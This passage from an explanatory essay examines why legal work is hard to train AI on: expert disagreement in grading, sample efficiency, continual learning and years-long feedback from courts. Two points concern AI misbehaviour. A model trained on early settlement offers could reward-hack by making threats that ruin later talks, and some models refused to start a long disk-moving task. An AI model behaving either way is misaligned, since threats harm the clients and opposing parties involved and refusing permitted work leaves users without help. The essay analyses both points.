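Even a perfect judge with a complete rubric would train the model to produce what some group of experts thinks is good, and legal experts often disagree. Nagl (2026) reviews the evidence in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*. When 15 or 16 graders marked the same German practice exams, the highest and lowest marks for a paper differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, but the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

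A standard formula from test theory explains the difference. If one grader has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ graders has reliability

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If two graders' scores correlate at $r = 0.58$, the average of five graders' scores has a reliability of 0.87, rising to 0.96 with 17 graders. So a developer can average away disagreement that is mostly random, such as when one grader was tired or another is always harsh. A model trained towards that average would have a steadier target than a junior lawyer who works for one partner. But high reliability only means that another 17 professors would rank the essays in much the same way, and they could all share a mistaken view.

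Disagreement among experts also limits how well anyone can test a model judge. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional tasks, agreement between two experts' marks scored 0.589, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better model judges agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and comparing judges with individual experts can't show much improvement beyond that. Agreement among judges is not a good substitute for agreement with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of rubrics that judges disagreed on most. The judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts did not measurably change.

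Part of the trouble may be that lawyers can recognise good work more easily than they can describe it. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate responses to 30 legal tasks, which 51 lawyers then assessed. The correlation between the intended ranking and the lawyers' ranking was 0.150 when the lawyers scored with rubrics and 0.908 when they chose between two responses. These correlations exaggerate the contrast because each task had only three quality levels. In single judgements, the lawyers favoured the better response 66.9% of the time when choosing between two and 54.2% of the time when scoring with rubrics, where chance is 50%.

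Developers can train on such lawyers' choices instead of rubrics, but this makes it harder to see what the model is being rewarded for. The choices also have a weakness, since about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better versions was associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, because thorough legal work tends to be longer. An individual lawyer agreed with the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases.

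Averaging doesn't help when experts have different tastes or favour different strategies. Suppose 60 of 100 partners would open settlement talks early in the supplier's case and 40 would file a motion first. A memo that recommends early talks gets the higher average score. RL pushes towards the highest score, so the model learns to recommend early talks nearly every time rather than 60% of the time. A firm could instead train a judge on one partner's choices and get a model whose output matches that partner's taste, which would be enough for many documents.

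A rubric could also give credit for any well-argued strategy. Similarly, German exam law bars examiners from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer. Nagl found no study that tested whether model judges can meet this standard.

None of these methods shows which strategy is better. A strange program that works will still pass its tests, but a judge trained on lawyers' opinions would mark down an unusual strategy that works if most lawyers wouldn't recognise its merit. Whether to open talks early depends on how the customer and the court would respond, which lawyers reading the memo can only guess.

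## Sample efficiency: how much data a model needs to learn a job

A junior lawyer learns to write memos from a few drafts that a partner has marked up. If models could learn like this, it would matter much less that legal work is hard to grade. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Language models learn in three ways, and some need far less data than others:

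- Pretraining starts from random weights and takes trillions of tokens.
- Further training adjusts the weights of a pretrained model to teach it a new skill, through examples or RL.
- In-context learning leaves the weights alone. The model picks up something new from its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. A model that has just read a firm's style guide can follow it immediately, but the lesson disappears when the session ends unless the system saves it.

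Pretraining is the wrong comparison for how a new law associate learns the job, because the associate arrives with two decades of education. The associate spends the first months learning which partner wants short memos and which terms the biggest client never accepts. A model doing the same job would have to learn such things from a few examples, as it can in context, and still know them a year later. But researchers have measured pretraining best, and most of the argument about sample efficiency starts there.

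### The gap between people and models

Patel doubts that models have become much better learners in the last few years. He thinks developers have made them more capable mainly by adding more and better data. He counts RL as a way of producing data, since the verifier selects the attempts worth learning from.

Patel's main evidence is the comparison between a person's 200 million tokens of language and a leading model's tens to hundreds of trillions. The human figure assumes 2,000 words an hour, which at 16 hours a day comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure and 200 trillion is a million times, so his description of the gap as close to a millionfold is near the top of the range. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives about 100 million words for a 13-year-old and 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, a ratio of 150,000.

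The comparison is a little unfair to models, because they also learn more than a person does. A single model can know some law from dozens of countries and also write Python and Portuguese, which no person can do. Nobody knows how much of the gap this breadth explains. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes an effort to study models trained on less data. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track, and test their grammar.

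Patel also points to how quickly competitors catch up. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a model's answers but can't see its developer's private training tricks, so he concludes that data drives most of the progress. This is weaker evidence than the word counts, because published research and staff who change employers could also explain the short lag.

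### Evolution and the senses

Patel rejects the common objection that evolution has already done the pretraining for people, arguing that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome would fit in about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution found a good way to learn and good goals for learning, but each person still has to acquire the equivalent of a model's weights during life.

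The genome is too small to hold a finished set of skills, but it could still give people a good starting point. The LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which researchers first trained a model on 160 million tokens of non-language patterns generated by simple random rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. A small amount of the right structure therefore saves data, but far too little to close a 100,000-fold gap.

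Evolution also can't easily explain why models need so much data for skills they learn after pretraining. As Patel points out, an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, and a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The LessWrong post replies that the teenager already has nearly two decades of experience. It cites a study in which researchers disguised the objects in a video game so that players couldn't recognise ladders, keys or enemies. Players then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2.

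Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post discusses, accepted this point in a comment but drew a different conclusion. He argued that if prior experience were the whole explanation, a developer could give an existing algorithm 18 years of varied experience and then 30 hours of driving, and get a competent driver. Nobody can do that today. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving, which is still hundreds of times more than a teenager needs.

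Another objection is that people also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. Patel accepts that this might bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Models train on 10 to 100 trillion, which is still 100 to 10,000 times as many. But the LessWrong post, which measures the data in bits, estimates that a child's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, roughly 15 times the information in a large 2026 text collection. The estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to convert a second of vision into tokens.

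Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence with much less sensory data. Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both, and adds that a fair comparison would also count the images that models train on. This is good evidence that the quantity of visual data doesn't explain human learning. It is weaker evidence against the idea that some contact with the physical world helps, because a deafblind child can still touch things, move them and find out what happens.

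### Would a larger model need less data?

The brain has around 100 trillion connections between its cells, and Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. Larger models do learn more from the same data, so a model the size of a brain might learn as efficiently as one. Patel tests this with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

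$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the last is the extra loss from limited data.

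Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to $N \times D$. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less data. The middle term then falls by about $a$% and the last term rises by about $b$%. At the best split, called compute-optimal, the two changes cancel out:

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{A}{N^a} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{B}{D^b}$$

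Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The middle term vanishes, so the developer can cut the data from $D$ to some smaller amount $D'$ before the loss returns to its old level:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \frac{B}{D^b} + \frac{A}{N^a} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

With the paper's values of $a$ = 0.34 and $b$ = 0.28, even an infinitely large model would need only about 8.5 times less data. A model with 20 times as many weights, about the size of the brain on Patel's figures, would need about 4.5 times less. Both reductions are far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

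The exact constants make little difference. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1.

The starting ratio of training tokens to weights makes more difference. The calculation assumes a compute-optimal model, which has about 20 training tokens per weight. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers train some models on 2,000 tokens per weight because small models are cheaper to run. For such a model, the corrected formula gives a data saving of about 160 times. But on Patel's figures, a model with 5 trillion weights is trained on 100 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight, so the smaller saving applies to the largest models.

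A more basic problem is that letting $N$ go to infinity takes the formula far outside the range it describes. It dates from 2022 and covers models with up to about 16 billion weights, trained on at most 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fitted badly for the few models with very little data per weight, which is the case Patel's calculation approaches. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the original data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that a shortage of data hurts large models more than small ones, while the formula implies that it hurts them equally. If anything, this means that making a model larger saves less data than Patel calculated.

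The formula also reflects the training methods of its time, and models trained with better methods learn more from the same data. Kim and colleagues used only 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a person. They went over the text many times, penalised large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result, even with unlimited computing power. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about seven improvements of that size, multiplied together, and nobody knows whether so many exist or whether their effects would multiply.

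They also tried the approach on a model that had already been pretrained, which is closer to the associate's position. With 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, their method beat ordinary training on 73 billion. A developer with a limited collection of legal documents might do something similar. The formula doesn't show whether this would work, because it predicts loss on general text and not skill at a job. It gives good reason to think that larger models alone won't learn as efficiently as people, but it sets no limit on what other methods could achieve, including any that automated research might find.

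### Why law is short of the right data

Inefficient learning matters most where data is scarce, and in law, data on how lawyers work is harder to find than finished documents. Courts publish huge numbers of opinions, and anyone can read the contracts that large companies file with regulators. But an opinion gives a judge's reasons for a decision, and usually reveals little about how the lawyers prepared the case or which arguments they dropped.

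Suppose the supplier from the earlier example sues for $80,000 and settles for $60,000 after a month of talks. The public record might contain the complaint and a notice that the case is over. It wouldn't contain the emails the lawyer read, the memo on the chances of winning, the advice to the client, the offers from each side or the drafts of the settlement. An associate on the case would see nearly all of this. The associate could also ask the partner why she turned down the first offer, since she may never have written down her reasons.

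Most of this material has to stay private. Lawyers have a duty to keep client information confidential, and legal privilege protects much of their advice from disclosure, even in court. Koenecke and colleagues note that these duties can limit what lawyers may do with documents, particularly when an AI system runs on another company's computers. A client who lets a firm use its files to win a case hasn't agreed to let a developer train a model on them, especially one the other side might later use.

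Public legal documents are also hard to use. Koenecke and colleagues describe how the documents are scattered across courts and commercial databases, whose owners have little reason to make bulk downloads easy. Some courts supply only scanned images. When software converts these to text, it can mix line numbers into sentences or attribute a prosecutor's words to someone else. US court opinions are free of copyright, but publishers can hold copyright in the summaries and commentary that make the opinions easier to use.

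Law firms have much of the missing data in their archives, including drafts with a partner's corrections. A firm could train a model on this data for its own use if its clients agreed. That would help most with work the firm does often, but the model would also learn the firm's mistakes.

### The market for expert work

Developers fill some of these gaps by paying people to produce the data. Patel describes job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit experts to do this. The listings are for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and due diligence for mergers (checks on a company before someone buys it), management consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. The industry earns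 billions of dollars a year.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one reason models need so much data. A model may need examples from experts before it succeeds at a task even occasionally. RL can then involve hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

Paid experts can supply the drafts and explanations that public records lack. But they can't hand over their clients' files, so they have to make up most of the facts. An invented merger doesn't involve a real buyer who is nervous or a real seller who is hiding a bad year. These exercises are useful, as practice trials are for law students, but they only partly replace real cases. Patel takes the size of the industry producing this data as a sign of how inefficiently models learn. Its size also shows that developers can afford to buy much of the data they need.

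### Why the inefficiency may not matter

Patel himself accepts the main counter-argument, that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never find work, but a model can learn that way.

As with building an RL environment, whether it makes financial sense to train a model for a task depends on how common the task is. Suppose it costs $5 million to teach a model one kind of legal work. If the model then does that work 10 million times, training adds 50 cents to the cost of each job. If only 500 such cases come up before the law changes, training adds $10,000 to each, and hiring a lawyer may be cheaper. Even without better sample efficiency, developers can therefore make a lot of progress by covering common tasks one at a time, starting with standard contracts and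 routine filings. The LessWrong post similarly argues that even if models stayed 100 times less efficient than people indefinitely, people would keep a secure advantage only in work that both costs more to automate than to pay people to do and changes faster than developers can retrain models.

The main uncertainty is how much legal work is predictable enough for training to cover in advance. Patel thinks some jobs are, while others bring problems every day that are unlike anything in the training data. He puts software engineering in the second group and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Many legal matters combine a common type of document with unusual facts. But a developer doesn't have to train a model for every combination if the model can learn what is unusual about a case by reading the file.

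In-context learning has improved very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve every game and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. By November, it listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

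The human baseline isn't very demanding, since it is the median player on each level, from panels of around ten members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Cheaper models are also still poor at the games. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82% in October. Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that AI always needs far more practice than a person to learn something new. If a model can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, it can probably pick up a partner's drafting preferences from a few corrected memos. But the games are easier to learn from in one respect, because the player finds out almost at once whether a move worked.

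### Remembering the lesson

Even within a single task, a model's efficiency depends on what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condensed older parts of a long session. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed a special setup to reach 100%.

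An associate remembers a correction for months, across many cases. AI systems can try to do the same by saving notes for later sessions or by changing the model's weights, which is called continual learning. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared the two approaches on visual puzzles. Each type of puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The system worked through a sequence of 200 puzzles of 25 types, and each type came back several times with new grids. It received one penalty point for every example it requested and every wrong answer, and 16 points if it failed.

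After the stream, the researchers tested the system on new grids from the same 25 types and on 100 types it had never seen. They then calculated how many points it saved compared with an otherwise identical system that had kept nothing. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

| What the system kept | Saving on familiar types | Saving on new types |
|---|---|---|
| Notes it chose to write | −1% | Little or none |
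| Every example it had requested | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each type of puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to the model's weights | 57% | 29% |

The model's own notes helped less than a simple file of old examples. Larger models may take better notes. GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, saved 74% on familiar types when its instructions told it to store and check a program for each type, but only about 7% on new types, which could be chance. Only training the weights made a model clearly better at puzzles it hadn't seen. For a law firm, notes might be enough to record a client's standard terms, but a model would probably need training to get better at unfamiliar cases.

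That training depended on a teacher model, GLM, which had expert instructions that Qwen couldn't see. Qwen learned by imitating what GLM would have done in the same position. Lenton and colleagues also tried RL and a method in which the model taught itself, but neither worked. Qwen was like an associate with a partner available at every step, but the strongest models have no stronger model to learn from.

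Changing the weights can also damage what a model already knows. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), researchers taught a model one group of skills and then trained it on others. Right after the first stage, it got 77–84% of answers exactly right, depending on which of three training methods they used. The later training quickly wiped out that performance with all three methods, including GRPO, the RL method described earlier.

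Forgetting seems to be manageable with extra work. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some of the lost knowledge is still in the model and can be recovered. It also describes experiments on models of up to 10 billion weights in which mixing a little old data into the new training nearly eliminated the loss. It reports that RL tends to cause less forgetting than training on fixed examples, although the result for GRPO shows that RL doesn't reliably prevent it. A developer can take these precautions a few times a year, but it would be much harder for a firm to take them after every case, which is roughly how often an associate learns something.

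### A legal model built on an open one

The best legal test so far is a project by Thomson Reuters, which owns large legal databases, and Imperial College London. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) further trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B with a focus on law, tax and journalism. They checked the model's older abilities throughout and mixed in earlier material to preserve them.

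| Test | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal agent benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Contract understanding | 68.4 | 71.0 |
| Average of all legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |

The Harvey scores are probably the share of individual criteria met, not of tasks fully completed. The final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, legal experts and reusable research, and the technical team had at most three dozen people. A large company can afford this, and the model lost little of its earlier ability. But the model learned from a large, carefully prepared collection of data rather than a few corrected drafts, so the project is better evidence that developers can pay for inefficient learning than that models have become efficient learners.

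The gain was also no larger than progress in general-purpose models would have produced. One such model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 86.9 on Harvey's benchmark and 78.3 on the legal average, almost the same as the specialised model.

Thomson Reuters had a clearer advantage when it added its private data directly. In a blind comparison of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson with access to licensed legal databases and Reuters news over five OpenAI and Anthropic systems with web access. The preference was strongest on legal questions. The comparison measures the databases as much as the model, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that they matter. Still, the result suggests that a model can partly make up for poor sample efficiency by looking things up, as lawyers do. This works for published law, but not for reasoning that no database records, such as why the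 partner turned down the first offer.

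## Slow and noisy feedback

The supplier in the earlier example settled for $60,000. That figure is the only verdict its lawyer will ever get on her work, and she can learn very little from it. Four things get in her way:

- Feedback delay is the time between doing a piece of work and learning whether it was good. She chose her arguments months before the customer paid.
- Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the quality of the work. The customer may have paid more because it was in a hurry, or less because it was short of cash.
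- A missing counterfactual is a result that nobody gets to see. If she had led with a different argument, the customer might have paid $70,000, or nothing.
- Credit assignment means working out which steps caused the result. The file may contain a thousand emails, calls and edits, and perhaps only one of them changed the customer's mind.

These problems don't always occur together. A hand of poker takes minutes but depends heavily on luck. Go involves no luck, but the loser has to work out which of a hundred or more moves was the mistake. Programs have beaten top players at both games because they can play millions of times, which averages out the luck and reveals which moves are good. Noise and credit assignment are therefore much smaller problems when a program can make many attempts. In law, delay makes attempts scarce, and no court will rehear a case to show how a different choice would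 have turned out.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, depends on comparing several attempts at the same task, but a lawyer makes only one attempt at each case. A developer could instead compare each result with a prediction of how the case would go, but then the quality of the training would depend on the accuracy of the prediction.

### How often results arrive

U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* reports how long federal cases took in the year to June 2026, and Law Gazette (2026) reports the same for England and Wales for April to June. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) puts a randomised trial at one to two years from design to publication. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* gives an average of 67.3 weeks for a systematic review, which gathers all the existing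 studies on a question.

| Work | Time until the result | Cycles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test of a piece of code | 10 seconds (assumed) | About 3 million |
| US federal civil case, until it ends in any way | 6.9 months (median) | 1.7 |
| US federal civil case, until trial | 33.7 months (median) | 0.4 |
| Larger civil claim in England and Wales, until trial | 55.9 weeks (median) | 0.9 |
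| Randomised clinical trial | 1–2 years | 0.5–1 |
| Research question answered by a systematic review | 67.3 weeks (average) | 0.8 |
| Contract that leads to a dispute after three years and then a US trial | 5.8 years | 0.2 |

The US median for all civil cases is unstable. It was 22.5 months a year earlier, probably because a federal court in northern Florida was closing a huge batch of old cases. Case length also varies by type. Above the Law's *The trajectory of civil cases in federal court* (2021) gives averages of 325 days for a group of contract cases and 787 days for cases about injuries caused by products.

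A law firm can run hundreds of cases at once, so it may get hundreds of results a year. But it can apply the lessons from one round of cases only in the next round, and a firm that learns from trials gets about four rounds in a decade. Choosing which research ideas to pursue is also a skill with slow feedback.

### How many cases it takes to learn something

Suppose a new way of opening a case raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A firm that wants to confirm this could assign cases at random to the old opening or the new one. The number of cases it needs in each group is roughly

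$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} = 1{,}600$$

where $p$ is the win rate and $d$ is the difference to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the firm an 80% chance of noticing a real improvement of this size (80% power). It needs 3,200 cases in all. A rise to 60% would take only 400 cases in each group, but a rise to 51% would take 40,000.

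Few lawyers see that many trials. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* lists 1,462 civil cases that ended at trial across all federal district courts in the year to September 2025. Even if a lawyer had used the new opening in every one of those trials, there would have been too few trials to fill one group.

This is the standard for proving that the opening works, but a model can learn without proof. RL adjusts the weights a little after every result, and it can learn about hundreds of choices from the same cases. With only a few hundred verdicts, however, luck would outweigh a five-percentage-point advantage, and many adjustments would be in the wrong direction.

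### The cases that judges never decide

Those 1,462 trials were 0.4% of the civil cases in the table, or 0.7% without the Florida court. According to Above the Law, settlement was the most common way for a federal civil case to end, at 31%. For England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 279,000 defended claims and 54,000 trials in 2025. Most of the other defended claims settle or are withdrawn. The same courts issued 1.2 million judgments, but 93% were default judgments, which a claimant typically wins because the other side never responds, so they provide almost no information about which arguments work.

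The missing cases differ systematically from the ones that judges decide. Suppose a trial would cost the supplier and the customer $20,000 each, and both put the supplier's chance of winning $80,000 at 60%. The supplier expects to come away with $28,000 and the customer expects to lose $68,000, so any settlement between those figures is better for both. If they care only about money, they go to trial only when

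$$(p_s - p_c)\,J > c_s + c_c$$

Here $p_s$ and $p_c$ are the supplier's and the customer's estimates of the supplier's chance of winning. $J$ is the sum at stake, and $c_s$ and $c_c$ are their costs. In this case, the supplier must rate its chances more than 50 percentage points higher than the customer does. Judges therefore see an unusual set of disputes, in which the two sides read the evidence very differently or want something besides money.

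Suppose a lawyer finds an argument so strong that most opposing parties pay as soon as they read it. These cases settle, often confidentially. The argument reaches a judge only when the other side has found a weakness in it, so it might win just half the time in published judgments. A model trained on those judgments would learn to treat the argument as ordinary.

### Fewer rewards for the same computing

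Waiting for a court to rule delays feedback without using computing power. A long coding task also delays feedback, but the developer pays for the model's computing time until the tests run. A budget of 10 billion tokens covers a million attempts at a task that takes 10,000 tokens, or 10,000 attempts at one that takes a million.

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the consequences in the essay on RL from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If a model passes with probability $p$, the information in a pass-or-fail result is

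$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result gives the model at most one bit of information, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, it gives only 0.08 bits. By contrast, Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits late in pretraining. He cites Steve Newman's point that a model practising on month-long projects would learn just one bit from each.

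Ord also gives reasons for caution. His figures are upper limits, and a model may not learn everything in its training data. A developer can give partial credit, which provides more information per attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others, because whether an attempt succeeded matters more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

Many people expected this to slow AI down. Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* describes two reasons they gave: rewards per unit of computing fall as tasks get longer, and developers could not immediately repeat the enormous early increases in computing for RL. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that RL training needs about 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more when it answers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and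 Becker, 2025) also ties progress on long tasks to growth in computing.

Progress on long tasks nevertheless sped up. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a large share of computing budgets.

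### Why the slowdown hasn't been visible

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* (2026), offers three possible explanations. One is that developers may get far more out of the same chips. He thinks training efficiency depends more on avoiding mistakes than on brilliant ideas, and repeats a story that GPT-4's training at first used a number format too imprecise for adding up many small values. Fixing a few errors like that could more than make up for the slowdown from longer tasks.

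He also suggests that progress may have slowed without anyone noticing, because people find it hard to judge a mind about as clever as their own. This is the weakest of his explanations, because neither a time horizon nor a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on anyone's impression of how clever a model is.

His last explanation is that models may have gained useful traits other than intelligence, such as better working memory or familiarity with their tools. He cites a well-known test in which models had to move disks between pegs in hundreds of steps. They failed because they refused to start such a long task, though they could easily have written a program to do it. Goedecke suspects that training on longer tasks taught models to keep going. If so, training on a modest number of long attempts could have had a large effect, because persistence helps with almost every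 long task.

Goedecke has no measurements for these explanations, and he says that even the developers probably don't know how much useful computing goes into a training run. Other work makes the first explanation more plausible. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues in reply to Ord that there is little data on RL and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

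Developers can also reduce some of the difficulty of training on long tasks. *h1* (2025) describes how to chain short problems with known answers into long ones and train a model on progressively longer chains, rewarding only the final answer. The model got significantly better at long problems without new human examples. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) discusses critics, models that estimate partway through an attempt how well it will turn out. A good critic allows training to start before the final result is known. The paper also discusses policy lag, which occurs when the model's weights change during a long attempt, so the result describes an older version of the model.

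None of these methods speeds up the courts. More chips can shorten a long coding task or run more copies of it, but the median federal trial still comes 33.7 months after filing. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because developers do better by starting later with improved methods and hardware. The verdict on a model's brief would therefore arrive in time to train a successor, perhaps several generations later. That feedback would still be useful, as old human briefs are, but much of it would concern mistakes the newer model no longer makes. Fast progress on long coding tasks is thus good evidence that developers can handle expensive feedback, but much weaker evidence that they can handle feedback that takes years.

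### Tests of models that are already out of date

Delay also affects anyone measuring how good AI is. A developer may train a model in a few months, but a careful study of how it performs at real work takes a year or more to appear.

In October 2024, for example, 127 law students did legal assignments with and without AI, including o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. Law360 covered the results the following March in *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The study was quick by academic standards, but OpenAI had already replaced o1-preview with the full version of o1 in December.

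The gap is usually longer in medicine. Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected 11,628 publications on language models in healthcare and measured the time between each one's publication and the release of the newest model it named. The average gap rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median gap was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints (papers released before peer review).

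The study attributes the difference to researchers' choice of models rather than to slow trials. Among studies of model families still in development, randomised trials were no further behind than other studies, but 62% of all the trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Slow research may still be partly to blame, because only 22 trials tested a current family and the study appears to date a model from the latest release in its family. If so, a two-year trial that began with an early GPT-4 would look almost current, while one that began with GPT-3.5 would count as a poor choice of model.

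Researchers also often test models that are already behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 evaluations in medicine, law, coding, education and science. In the median paper, the best model available at the estimated time of testing was ahead of the one used by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, the gap was only about a third as large, so its true size is uncertain. About half of all abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general.

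An old result can still be correct. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old, but points out that age alone doesn't show how hard the task was or how good the test was. Published failures tend to go out of date faster than published successes, because later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones. Developers announce coding scores on the day they release a model, so anyone who compares those scores with published trials in law or medicine will overestimate the gap between the fields.

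### Ways round the delay

The simplest approach is to use a proxy, an early sign of success. A lawyer can find out within months whether a complaint survives the customer's first attempt to have it dismissed, and perhaps within weeks how much the customer first offers to settle. Both results come from a real judge or opponent, and both are available even in cases that later settle. But a model trained to get high first offers might learn to make threats that ruin later talks, a form of reward hacking.

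Proxies have misled people even where feedback is fast. Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. In biology, leading models beat experts on written tests of laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The written tests didn't measure manual skill or whether a beginner knows what to ask. The trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more.

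Developers can avoid the delay by training a model to predict the outcomes of cases that courts have already decided, keeping some cases back to test it. This could improve the estimate behind settlement advice, such as the 60% chance in the supplier's case. The test cases must be newer than the model's training data, or the model may have memorized who won. Judges also usually write up the facts after reaching a decision, so their account can reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

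A model that predicts case results accurately may still give bad advice. Suppose the side with an expert witness wins more often, but only because lawyers rarely pay for an expert in a weak case. A model could use this pattern to make accurate predictions, yet wrongly tell the supplier that hiring an expert would rescue a bad claim. Past cases also leave out most settlements, for the reasons above.

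Simulation would show what real cases can't, which is how a case would have turned out if it had been handled differently. One model could play the judge and others the customer and its lawyer, while the model in training argued the supplier's case a thousand times. Reed doubts this can work for most jobs. He argues that the necessary data depends on what people want, which nobody can know until they act, and that an AI system without access to real results couldn't tell whether it was improving.

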